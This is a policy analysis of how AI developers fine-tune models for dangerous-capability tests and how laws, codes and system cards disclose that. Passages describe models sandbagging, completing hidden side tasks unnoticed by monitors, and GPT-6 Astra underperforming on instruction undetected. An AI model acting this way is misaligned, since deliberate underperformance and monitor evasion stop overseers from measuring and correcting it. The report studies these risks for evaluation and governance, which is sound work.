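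Anthropic's commitment was also weaker than OpenAI's 2023 promise because Anthropic only had to "consider" what attackers could gain from fine-tuning, which it could do by estimating the gain instead of measuring it. At a minimum, it promised only general training to follow instructions, use tools and refuse less. Like a helpful-only model, a model trained this way may have had no practice on the dangerous task.

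The policy also required Anthropic to reassess a model after a fourfold increase in effective compute, or once six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and other elicitation methods had accumulated. Between assessments, Anthropic would informally forecast how much such improvements might raise the results. A result that has to remain valid for six months therefore needs a larger margin below the threshold than one that the developer will replace in three.

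Anthropic's original 2023 policy used a three-month interval and aimed for an explicit buffer equal to a sixfold increase in effective compute. A buffer measured in compute is hard to apply to tuning. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that practice questions cut the compute models needed to begin beating chance on MMLU by a factor of about 23, a reduction much larger than a sixfold buffer would cover. They tested base models with little earlier practice, so the effect on a finished frontier model would probably be smaller. Anthropic has since replaced version 2.2 of the policy with a third version.

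Google DeepMind built the margin into the score that triggers action. In version 2.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, from February 2025, it described "alert thresholds" for its early-warning tests. A model that reaches one may reach the dangerous level itself before the next round of testing. In the notation above, the alert threshold is

A = T − m

so a model that scores below A has also passed the test that AI Lab Watch proposed. An alert threshold makes a rule-out claim easier to check, because the developer has to choose the margin before it sees the score. The margin still has to be large enough to cover any tuning that the developer leaves out.

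Google DeepMind wrote that it would try to equip models with scaffolding and "other augmentations", to reflect the systems people were likely to build with them. That phrase could include tuning, or it could mean only additions such as a search tool. In its *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025, Meta likewise promised to test the model with tools and scaffolding that a particular threat actor might use. When a developer publishes weights, as Meta then did, a realistic threat actor can also fine-tune the model.

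### When a benchmark number is the threshold

In all of these policies, benchmark scores are only part of the evidence. Some developers have instead written a specific benchmark score into their rules. Magic, which builds AI for programming, said in its 2024 *AGI Readiness Policy* that if its models scored above 50% on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, it would put a full system of dangerous-capability tests in place before developing them much further.

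Anyone can check a rule like this, which is an advantage over a committee's judgement based on unpublished thresholds. But the rule applies to whatever score the developer produces. Suppose a model scores 44% untuned and 53% after tuning on similar problems, and the limit lies between the two. Only the tuned version exceeds the limit, even if both would be equally useful to someone who could do the same tuning.

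A developer could therefore stay under the limit without making its model any safer, by leaving practice problems out of its training or stopping the practice early. It might do this without intending to evade the limit. A developer that trains heavily on programming for commercial reasons would reach the same limit sooner than a competitor with an equally capable model. Similarly, newer models outscored older ones on GSM8K until all of them had the same practice.

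Because crossing Magic's limit led only to more testing, crossing it unnecessarily would have wasted some time and money, while avoiding it could have left a dangerous ability untested. A rule of this kind works better if it applies to the higher of the tuned and untuned scores. If crossing the limit instead blocked a release, the developer would also need to check whether a tuned score reflected fit to the benchmark before acting on it.

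A developer can meet a numeric limit on a model's behaviour by tuning the model to score below it. For example, xAI's *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025 allows deployment only if a model answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries, which are requests for dangerous help that a model should refuse. It also requires a rate of dishonest answers below 1 in 2 on MASK, a benchmark of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure.

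For instance, a model that answers 80 of 1,000 restricted queries (8%) is over the limit. After training on similar queries, it might answer only 30, which is under the limit. The training may have made the model refuse dangerous requests in general, or it may have taught the model to recognise the benchmark's phrasing. Testing the model on new queries written in a different style and trying to get round its refusals would help to show which happened.

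Neither result would show how much the model could help someone who had the weights and removed the refusals, as many people have done with gpt-oss. A limit on how often a model answers can support a claim about a hosted product's safeguards, but a model could easily stay within that limit while having abilities far above a capability threshold.

A developer that used a benchmark score as a limit on dangerous ability would have to fix the test conditions too. For example, a limit of 50% on a single attempt is much looser than the same limit on ten attempts. The rule would need to state the number of attempts, the version of the model, and the data and computation used for tuning. The developer would also have to update the tuning as methods improved. Otherwise, the limit would become easier to stay under while attackers got better at using the model.

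## What laws, codes and reporting standards ask developers to disclose

A developer can rewrite its own framework, as OpenAI did when it narrowed its promise to test tuned models, but it has less freedom under a law, or under a reporting standard that outsiders can check its system cards against. To interpret a tuned model's score, a reader needs to know that the developer tuned the model, on what data, and with how much effort. Few existing rules clearly require developers to disclose all of this.

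### Documentation under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, covers general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. It places extra duties on developers of the most advanced ones, which may pose "systemic risks" such as helping people carry out biological attacks or large-scale hacking.

The EU AI Act's Annex XI lists the technical documentation that developers of general-purpose models must keep. This includes the training methods, the computing power used, and the type, origin and amount of data used for training and testing. Developers of models with systemic risk must add a detailed description of their evaluation strategies and results and, where applicable, of "model adaptations, including alignment and fine-tuning".

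A developer that trained its released model on a benchmark's training split should therefore have a record of doing so, although a general description of an enormous dataset could easily omit a few thousand questions. The annex is less clear about a copy that the developer tuned for one test and never released. "Model adaptations" could include that copy, or it could mean only changes to the product. The developer has to provide this documentation only on request, and only to national authorities and the AI Office (the European Commission body that enforces these rules), so the public may never see it.

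### Elicitation under the EU Code of Practice

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) turns the Act's general duties into more specific commitments. Signing is voluntary. Developers that sign can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act, though following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

Under the Code's Safety and Security chapter, signatories must use at least state-of-the-art elicitation when they fully assess a model with systemic risk. Their methods must minimise the risk of underestimating the model's capabilities, including when the model is sandbagging. The chapter gives fine-tuning, scaffolding, tools and prompt engineering as examples of suitable methods, so a signatory doesn't have to tune every model it tests. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which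 compares eight developers, also treats these methods as examples.

When a signatory tests a model, it has to match the elicitation abilities of the misusers in its risk scenarios. If it plans to publish the weights, those misusers will almost certainly include people who can tune the model, so testing only an untuned version would be hard to defend. For a hosted model, the need to test a tuned version depends largely on whether the scenarios include theft of the weights, and signatories write the scenarios themselves.

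The Code's security rules already describe a possible thief as a group about as capable as ten experienced cybersecurity professionals, with several months and up to €1 million to spend on the break-in. That budget does not cover training. Even so, a signatory that has to guard against such a group could reasonably ask what the group would do with the stolen weights, and tune its own test copy accordingly.

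The elicitation rules do not apply to the "lighter-touch" evaluations that signatories must run throughout a model's life, which can be simple automated tests without tuning. Signatories use the results to help decide whether to carry out a fuller assessment, so a misleadingly low untuned score could delay the assessment that would have corrected it. They must still complete a full assessment before putting the model on the market.

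The Code also relaxes some duties, including outside evaluation, for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the earlier one on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk. The equal-tuning experiments suggest that the new model could score lower despite having more underlying ability, if the earlier model had more training on the test task. The Code requires a safety margin for measurement error in this comparison, but it doesn't require both models to have had the same training on the task.

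### Reports to the AI Office and access for evaluators

Before placing a model with systemic risk on the market, a signatory must prepare a Model Report for the AI Office. The report must include all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risks and describe how the signatory elicited the model's abilities. It must also show how scores compare across model versions and test settings, and provide at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.

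A signatory that tuned a model for a dangerous-capability test would have to tell the AI Office. If it had also tested the model untuned, it would normally have to report both scores. But the Code doesn't specify how much detail a signatory must give about elicitation, and the amount can vary with the risk. One official might accept "We fine-tuned the model on relevant biology tasks", while another might want the number of examples and the computing time. The signatory has to keep a more detailed description of the evaluations for at least ten years, and the AI Office can request it.

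The report must also justify the conclusion that the risk is acceptable, including the signatory's safety margin, which must allow for abilities the tests missed. If evaluation methods later improve enough to undermine this justification, the signatory must update the report. For example, a new tuning method that greatly raised the scores of similar models could require an update.

Signatories disclose much less to the public. They publish a summary only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. A summary with a high-level description of the results could easily omit that the model was tuned on the benchmark.

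Outside evaluators can get more access than ordinary readers. Signatories to the Code must usually involve independent evaluators and give them adequate access, which can include a helpful-only model, relevant training data and past test results. The Code gives 20 business days as an example of enough time for most evaluations. It mentions access to gradients, the calculations training uses to adjust a model's weights, but not permission to fine-tune. An evaluator with gradients and enough computing power might be able to produce its own tuned score instead of relying on the developer's. Much of this access is required only "as appropriate", which leaves room for disagreement.

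### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office began enforcing these rules on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Office can request documents, get access to a model to run its own evaluation, and require a developer to reduce risks. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

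The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2026). It also asked developers of models with systemic risk about their additional duties. The office can therefore ask how a developer produced a particular score, whether or not the developer signed the Code.

The EU AI Office may not have time to examine individual scores. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the office as significantly under-resourced for its mandate. To examine scores, it would need staff who could notice that a learning rate was badly chosen or that the practice questions had a different format from the test.

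Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, objects instead that the Code lets developers decide what is relevant and how to describe it, so they can comply while disclosing little. One of her examples is OpenAI's decision to count refusals as successes when testing GPT-6 Astra. That choice is cautious for a rule-out claim, because it can only raise the score, but it would make a rule-in claim less reliable. She wants regulators to publish a list of the points at which developers make such judgements, and to require a justification at each. The choice of whether to tune, and when to stop, would be a good candidate for the list.

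The AI Office is also considering giving outside evaluators closer access. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) announces a January 2027 workshop on "embedded" evaluators, independent experts who would work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. The topics include access to training data, the right to publish findings, and a company's grounds for redacting them. An embedded evaluator could check the training records for practice questions, which is almost impossible for someone outside the company.

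### State laws in the United States

California's *Senate Bill 53* (SB 53, 2025) applies its main disclosure duties to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they define and assess capability thresholds. With each new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

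The disclosure rules don't mention elicitation or fine-tuning. Fine-tuning appears only in the definition of a frontier model, which counts the computing power used for it towards the 10²⁶ operations. A developer could probably comply by reporting that a model stayed below a threshold, without saying whether it had tuned the model first. Giving an evaluator a tuned test copy doesn't count as deploying a model, so it wouldn't trigger a separate report either.

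SB 53 can still apply to tuning indirectly. Developers must comply with the frameworks they publish, so a voluntary promise to tune is legally binding for as long as it remains in the framework. If OpenAI released a frontier model's weights without first tuning the model, California could ask whether the company had followed its framework. OpenAI could reply that the framework mentions such tuning only as an example.

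The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time. Suppose an open-weight model scored 45% before tuning and 68% after, against a threshold of 60%, and its developer published only the 45% as evidence that the model was safe. That would look misleading, but a court would have to decide whether it was materially misleading. A developer that never ran the tuned test would be in a safer legal position, which unfortunately gives developers a reason not to run it.

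*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains the thinking behind SB 53. California trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while public bodies gain the power to check the companies' claims. As it implements the law, the state still has to decide, among other things, how detailed the frameworks should be. It could ask companies to describe how they elicit their models' capabilities.

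Singer and colleagues add that SB 53 has already inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *New York RAISE Act* (2026), from the business news outlet The Paypers, the act will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Neither duty in itself requires a developer to explain how it obtained a benchmark score.

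Illinois goes further by requiring annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor who compared a developer's framework with its test records could find that the developer had skipped tuning it had promised. If the framework promised no tuning, the auditor might have nothing to object to.

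### Voluntary standards

STREAM, McCaslin and colleagues' proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, addresses elicitation much more directly than the state laws do. Developers that follow it identify the exact model version they tested, describe any active safeguards, explain their elicitation methods, and report results under alternative test conditions, which could include an untuned run. This information should let readers tell whether a score came from the released model, a helpful-only copy or a tuned copy.

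STREAM covers only chemistry and biology, and it is voluntary. It could gain legal force through SB 53, which requires developers to describe how they incorporate national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices" into their frameworks. If enough developers adopted STREAM, it might qualify as a best practice, but a developer would still only have to explain its approach to the standard.

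Other guidance is more about how to test than what to report. The Frontier Model Forum recommends testing with low-refusal models. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's draft *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) treats fine-tuning as one way misusers might adapt a model. Taylor and colleagues, whose red team came partly from the UK AI Security Institute, recommend tuning on the test task to counter sandbagging. A developer could follow all this advice without publishing anything about the data it used.

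### Proposals from researchers

*Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a simpler disclosure. Whenever developers publish results on a public test, they should release their training data or report how much of the test appears in it. The paper compares this to statisticians reporting confidence intervals. Developers could choose how to measure overlap, as long as they explained their method.

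A survey covered the main models of 30 developers, using results published before September 2024. Only nine models came with enough information about overlap between training and test data. Developers had released the training data for four of them and published an analysis of the overlap for the other five. The survey's standard was lenient, because a clear analysis counted regardless of how good its method was.

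The proposal would expose contamination but not tuning. Overlap counts only test data, so a developer could train a model on thousands of examples from a benchmark's training split and still report an overlap of zero. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues mention accusations that OpenAI cheated with o3 on ARC-AGI as the kind of dispute that better reporting could prevent. An overlap figure would have shown whether the test puzzles had leaked into training, but it wouldn't have shown that o3 was trained on public puzzles, as OpenAI and ARC Prize disclosed.

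*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025), from the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, covers safeguards rather than training data. It calls on companies to report scores before and after adding safeguards such as refusals. The first score shows what the model could do if someone bypassed the safeguards, and the second shows whether they work.

To illustrate the idea, FAR.AI tested four models against two invented limits. It counted a model as highly capable if it scored above 60% on the chemistry part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, and as poorly protected if it complied with more than 20% of dangerous requests. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both scored 70% to 75% on the chemistry part, but GPT-4o complied with half the requests and o1 with fewer than 15%. Using either measure alone would have hidden an important difference. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 55% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 45%, and both complied with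 fewer than 15% of requests, so FAR.AI suggested that they might be safe even with broader access.

That last suggestion shows why removing safeguards isn't enough. FAR.AI had no access to versions without safeguards, so it used questions mild enough that the models would answer them. It also didn't tune the models on the task. Claude scored only five points below the limit, so a modest gain from tuning would have put it above. For a model whose weights might become public, a developer would need to report a tuned score without safeguards as well as the two scores FAR.AI proposes.

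### The case for secrecy and the case for openness

Developers have some good reasons not to publish everything. Their training data and reinforcement learning methods are commercially valuable, and SB 53 and the Code let them withhold such information from public documents. A full account of how to raise a model's score on pathogen troubleshooting could also help someone with harmful aims do the same, which is why Wallace and colleagues withheld details of the gpt-oss training. And if developers publish test questions, later models may train on them.

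A claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability is only as credible as the effort made to disprove it. If a developer reports a low score without explaining how it tried to draw out the model's full ability, readers can't tell whether the model lacks the capability or the test failed to reveal it. A mistaken claim would mostly harm people outside the company, which has a commercial interest in releasing the model.

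There are reasons both to publish the amount of tuning and to withhold it. If 16 examples are enough to bring out a dangerous skill in an open-weight model, that is among the most important facts a regulator could learn about the model, but it would also encourage someone who wants to misuse the model to try. For most models, though, publishing the number of examples and the computing time would reveal little about how to repeat the tuning, and the examples themselves are far more sensitive.

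Developers can also disclose different things to different readers. The AI Office receives Model Reports without redactions, except those required by national security law, and EU law keeps the reports confidential. Under SB 53, a developer that redacts a public document must describe the kind of information removed and the reason, as far as it safely can, and keep the unredacted version for five years. A developer could publish the scores, the amount of tuning and a general description of the data, and show the examples only to regulators and vetted evaluators. This wouldn't satisfy a reader who distrusts both the developer and the regulator, but it would answer most objections about trade secrets and hazards.

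### A worked disclosure entry

Suppose the developer in the earlier invented example, with the indicative threshold of 60%, reports everything about its troubleshooting test. All the details in the table are invented. "None by name" means that no rule or proposal above specifically mentions the item.

| Item | The developer's entry | Who would require it |
|---|---|---|
| Version tested | Helpful-only copy of the release model, tuned for this test | EU Code, STREAM |
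| Tuned score | 68% on 100 held-out questions | EU Code, STREAM; SB 53 as part of a summary |
| Untuned score | 45% on the same questions | EU Code and STREAM, if the developer measured it |
| Score with refusals active | 6% | FAR.AI; EU Code, if the developer measured it |
| Tuning data | 2,000 questions from the benchmark's training split | STREAM; EU Code, in unspecified detail |
| Test questions found in training data | 2 of 100 | Zhang, Klyman and colleagues |
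| Misuser assumed | Someone with the weights and $10,000 | EU Code, as part of the risk scenario |
| Safety margin | 10 points | EU Code |
| Computing used for tuning | 30 hours on one H100 chip | None by name |
| Settings tried | Three learning rates, with the best chosen on validation questions | None by name |
| Earlier practice | 5,000 similar questions in the model's general training | None by name |
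| Weaker reference model | 30% before the same tuning, 34% after | None by name |
| Fresh benchmark | 46% before tuning, 67% after | None by name |

FAR.AI's proposal also calls for a score without safeguards, but either 45% or 68% would qualify. The EU Code includes a general duty to report anything relevant to understanding the results, which could cover the last five items. But the developer would be the first to judge what was relevant, and the Code doesn't require developers to test a reference model or a fresh benchmark.

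In this example, those two tests indicate that tuning mainly removed obstacles. The earlier practice would also make a comparison with a less practised model unfair.

Computing time may be the most useful item that no law, code or standard clearly requires developers to disclose. At about $4.50 an hour, 30 hours would cost $135. Anyone with the weights and the public training split could afford to repeat the tuning, so the developer could not use the untuned model's 45% score to support a rule-out claim for an open release. A public summary under SB 53 could omit both the tuning and its cost.

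## What developers and outside evaluators disclose in practice

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published system cards for their new frontier models, Claude Mythos 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra respectively. Both companies describe which versions they tested, what tools those versions had and how those versions scored. Neither reports a biology score from a version tuned on the benchmark, although each concluded that its model did not reach the company's higher biology threshold.

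Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers one set of weights offered in two forms. Fable 5.1 is for general use and blocks dangerous work in fields such as biology, while Mythos 5.1 has fewer restrictions and goes only to vetted users. A model reaches CB-1, Anthropic's lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the scarce experts whose skills are now the main barrier to developing new weapons. The two thresholds resemble OpenAI's High and Critical levels.

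The table covers five threshold decisions. "None reported" means the developer's account of those tests mentions no task-specific tuning, though there may have been some.

| Threshold and decision | Version tested | Task-specific tuning | Tools and computation | Basis for the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1: treated as reached | Earlier helpful-only copy for several scores | None reported | Web search and research tools for human testers | High scores on two of three automated tests, and precaution |
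| Anthropic, CB-2: ruled out | Final version for automated tests; mostly the helpful-only copy for human testers | None reported | 2 to 24 hours and 1 to 2 million tokens per automated attempt | Weaknesses that human testers found, despite high automated scores |
| OpenAI, High in biology: treated as reached | Astra, with refusals counted as correct | None reported | Scaffolding and prompting "where relevant" | Three of four tests above their indicative thresholds |
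| OpenAI, Critical in biology: ruled out | Astra, plus a helpful-only version on three of four tests | None reported | Varied by test, including Python, web search and specialised biology models | No test above its indicative threshold |
| OpenAI, Critical in cybersecurity: reached | Astra, with vetted users' access for at least some results | None reported | Web access and up to 64 helper agents in expert-led tests | Benchmarks and attacks on real software |

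OpenAI does mention fine-tuning, but only as one of several things that could bring out more ability than its tests found.

### Claude Mythos 5.1

Refusals lowered the scores on the CB-1 tests, so Anthropic took several of the scores from a helpful-only copy saved earlier in training. The card's summary of findings states that every test was run on the final version, which contradicts the fuller account a few pages later. A reader who read only the summary would be wrong about which model produced those scores.

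The model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, where Anthropic considers anything above 0.80 notable. On the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which asks about laboratory problems and includes images, it scored 0.58, compared with an expert average of 0.221. It did badly on another test, which involves evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders, but Anthropic doubts that this test measures real success and plans to drop it. Anthropic already treated earlier models as CB-1 and did the same here, so a higher score from tuning would not have changed that decision.

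Anthropic updated its VCT software to support newer models' reasoning settings. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 on the old version and 0.55 on the new one, while Claude Mythos 5 went from 0.56 to 0.59, which reversed their order. Anthropic does not consider these changes meaningful, and they aren't when both models score far above the expert average. If a score were close to a threshold, however, a change of a few points could determine whether the model crosses it.

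For CB-2, by contrast, Anthropic made a rule-out claim. It based the claim on what human testers saw, because Mythos 5.1 scored well on automated tests. On a task of modelling and designing RNA sequences, the model beat the 75th percentile of 57 people recruited from the top of the American job market for machine learning in biology. The testers found that it rarely had new ideas, presented guesses as firm figures for yields and doses, and made over-optimistic plans. The biology experts gave its help a median rating of 2 out of 4.

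Most of those testers used the helpful-only copy, and Anthropic suspects that the weaknesses were somewhat worse in that copy than in the final model. Anthropic saw similar weaknesses in the final model too, so it kept its conclusion with modestly less confidence. This complicates the common assumption that a helpful-only model shows more of what a model can do. Removing refusals may have weakened this one's judgement, and it still refused occasionally.

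Some of the weaknesses also look more like habits than missing knowledge. When testers challenged an over-optimistic plan, the model readily revised it, so it could apparently produce a better plan than it first offered. A developer could test this by training a copy on well-criticised research plans and seeing whether the over-optimism went away. Anthropic reports that better prompting and scaffolding helped somewhat, but that the gaps in ideas and knowledge remained even with persistent effort, which is decent evidence that poor elicitation was not the whole problem.

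The wording of the threshold may have mattered more than any of this. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's novel-weapons threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" threat actors, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. According to the article, Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, a review of all its models, accepts that they may significantly help such actors but concludes that they do not meet the new threshold. A change in the threshold can alter the conclusion even when better elicitation has corrected a score that was too low.

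### Anthropic's elicitation comparisons

Anthropic reports no task-specific tuning, but it varied how much help the model got. In the standard RNA test, Mythos 5.1 had two hours and a million tokens for each attempt. In another version, it had 24 hours, two million tokens and eight scored reports by an earlier model, which it was told to improve on. Its scores rose on every measure, while earlier models had improved on all but one.

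The model practiced using examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. Given these examples and more time, it could do better than its two-hour scores indicated, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the examples from that of the extra time. A copy tuned on similar design problems would have been a natural third condition.

Anthropic also compared Mythos 5.1 with an older model, Claude Mythos Preview, on LinuxArena, which measures how often a model can complete a hidden side task without a monitoring system noticing. It optimised the prompts for both models in an equivalent way, as train-before-test gives models equivalent training. Mythos Preview completed the side task unnoticed 15% of the time against the monitor in use when that model was released. Against a stronger monitor, Mythos 5.1 did so 22% of the time without extended reasoning and 13.9% with it. If Anthropic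 had optimised the prompt only for the new model, the increase in risk would have looked larger than it was.

Anthropic has also fine-tuned models and measured the results in dangerous fields. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an outside commentary on the report of that name, describes how Anthropic fine-tuned base models on transcripts from its products to test its defences against rivals who collect Claude's answers and train their own models on them. Anthropic counts such an attack as successful only if it uses roughly 10,000 transcripts or more and produces a real improvement on high-risk coding, hacking or biology tasks. The work therefore examined what another model could learn from Claude rather than what Claude could do after tuning.

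Anthropic's tests of AI research ability raise a further elicitation problem. In CoBench, a model has to find the causes of problems that Anthropic's engineers once solved. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85%. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* gives a score of 62.8% for an unreleased system called Model 2, up from 54.8% for Mythos Preview. Mythos 5.1 scored slightly lower than Opus 5, even though Anthropic's staff found it somewhat more useful for this kind of work, possibly because Mythos 5.1 tended to stop investigating sooner on the same budget. Tuning can remove that sort of behaviour, although Anthropic doubts that stopping early had much effect on the score.

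### GPT-6 Astra's refusals in biology

Astra refused so many questions in OpenAI's High-level biology tests that its raw scores meant little. OpenAI therefore also reports each score with every refusal counted as a correct answer.

| Test | Indicative threshold | Raw score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
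| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

The adjustment changed the result on tacit knowledge. Of the 60 questions, Astra answered 38 correctly, declined 16 and got 6 wrong. SecureBio handles refusals differently and leaves them out. If *c* is the share of correct answers and *r* the share of refusals, the two methods give

OpenAI: c + r  SecureBio: c / (1 − r)

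On the tacit-knowledge test, SecureBio's method would have given 38/44 (86%), still above the threshold. OpenAI's method gives a higher figure whenever there is at least one refusal and at least one wrong answer, so it suits a rule-out claim.

OpenAI calls its adjusted figure a conservative upper bound on performance, but the adjustment accounts only for refusals. It still counts wrong answers as wrong, even if a little practice would have corrected them. This makes little difference on the tacit knowledge test, where Astra gave six wrong answers, but it matters more on ProtocolQA, where Astra got more than half the questions wrong and OpenAI had already shown with gpt-oss how to make practice data for the test. ProtocolQA also has only 108 questions, which gives a 95% margin of error of about 9 points, so an adjusted score of 45.4% is not clearly below 54%. OpenAI treated Astra as High because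 of its results on the other three tests, so the ProtocolQA score did not affect that classification.

OpenAI's conclusion that Astra was below the Critical level in biology did depend on low scores. OpenAI used four tests of prediction in biological design, three of them new and based on unpublished laboratory data. Astra came closest to the threshold on a test about AAV, a harmless virus used in gene therapy. It had to predict which altered versions of the virus's shell would assemble properly, and it scored 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600. OpenAI also ran a helpful-only version on the other three tests. That version did better than Astra on two and worse on one, and both scored well below the thresholds on all three. Where the helpful-only version did worse, OpenAI used Astra's higher score, which is the right choice for a rule-out claim.

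The AAV test gives Astra 5,000 labelled examples, which it uses during the test to build a statistical predictor. Astra's own weights don't change, so its score of 0.528 is untuned. OpenAI describes its thresholds for these tests as preliminary and says they were difficult to set. With a gap of 0.072 and no tuned result, the AAV test is weaker evidence for the rule-out claim than the other three.

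A second reason to try tuning was that when OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on evaluations, Astra could do so without the company's monitors noticing. OpenAI therefore can't rely on an absence of warnings from those monitors to rule out underperformance, and Taylor and colleagues' experiments suggest that training on the test task is a better check. The monitors' failure isn't evidence that Astra underperformed on the biology tests, where nobody had asked it to.

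### The August warning about Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in cybersecurity, but it named no benchmark and gave no scores. On 18 August, it reported "preliminary evidence" that Astra might meet the threshold, again without results. Outsiders could see that the company was acting on a warning but could not judge how strong the warning was.

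The first figures, released on 1 September, showed that Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra's training data might have included these flaws, so it built a second benchmark from 20 flaws that became known more recently. Astra far outperformed its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on that benchmark too, and used two previously unknown flaws in the process.

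The system card followed two days later and explained the worry. In one ExploitBench task, Astra failed to exploit its assigned flaw, then recalled a different, published flaw and exploited that instead. In expert-led tests, OpenAI's specialists supervised Astra for safety but gave it no ideas. It broke into a widely used browser after 29 hours. The specialists then found that the copy it had attacked lacked some of the public version's protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to the public version.

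This rule-in claim is well supported. Contamination was the most obvious reason the high benchmark score might be misleading, and OpenAI tested for it with new problems and real targets. The delay is harder to assess. Publishing half-finished tests of a dangerous model also carries risks, but OpenAI could have named the benchmarks on 7 August without helping any attacker.

### Similar tests under different conditions

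Anthropic also used ExploitBench, but its headline score is not directly comparable with OpenAI's. OpenAI counts what a model achieves over five attempts at each flaw, and gives full marks if any attempt succeeds completely. Anthropic's equivalent figure uses three attempts chosen at random. A model with a 40% chance of complete success on each independent attempt would have a 78% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts and a 92% chance in five.

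The AAV tests differ more, though both came from the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 no internet access and no labelled examples of the sequences to be predicted. It would consider the model notably capable if it beat a simple use of ESM-2, a public protein model, by reasoning alone, and Mythos 5.1 did. OpenAI gave Astra web search and thousands of labelled examples, and set a threshold of about twice the score of a simple ESM-2 baseline, which Astra did not reach. Because the conditions and thresholds differed, these results don't establish which model is more dangerous at this task, though someone who read only the conclusions might think it was Anthropic's.

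Both companies describe these conditions well enough for a careful reader to notice the difference. Readers would have had no warning if either company had tuned its model without disclosing it.

### Google DeepMind and open-weight developers

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a separate section of about a page on elicitation, before the results for each kind of risk. Its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks also includes a part on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance. This layout makes rule-out claims easier to check. OpenAI's card gives a two-sentence general account of elicitation at the start of its capability assessment, and readers have to gather the rest from individual tests.

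Fortune reported that Google promised in 2025 to publish a fuller safety report "once per model family". The AI governance expert Kevin Bankston worried that Google might then stop publishing separate results for fine-tuned versions, such as those for coding or cybersecurity, which can behave very differently from the original model. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page does list some specialised models separately, including ones for robotics and for operating a computer. A separate card is useful for assessing these models' safety only if it includes new tests of dangerous capabilities.

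Among open-weight developers, disclosure ranges from detailed accounts of worst-case tuning, as for gpt-oss, to nothing. The July 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* compared seven companies and listed "None" for chemical and biological tests of DeepSeek R1, whose weights are public. R1 dates from early 2025, so this entry does not show what DeepSeek does now. But the lack of R1 results is a worse gap than a missing tuned score in Anthropic's or OpenAI's card, because anyone can tune R1 and DeepSeek had published neither a tuned nor an untuned score.

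### What access outside evaluators had

METR tested Mythos 5.1 for its ability to automate AI research. METR had API access for ten business days and could read the model's reasoning. Anthropic also gave it scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. METR's account in Anthropic's system card does not mention permission to fine-tune the model.

METR ran three tests of its own. Mythos 5.1 did much better than public Claude models on one of them, speeding up the training of a small language model, but METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had optimised its models' training for similar tasks. That would be training on the test task, and an evaluator with only API access has little way to confirm it. The model performed below expert level on the other two tests, which need more judgement.

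METR worded its conclusions to fit this evidence, calling the assessment preliminary and writing that the model was "likely unable" to fully and reliably automate frontier projects lasting several weeks. It also said it was not checking whether the model complied with any particular threshold. Anthropic correctly found the results consistent with its own assessment of low risk, but they are not an independent rule-out claim.

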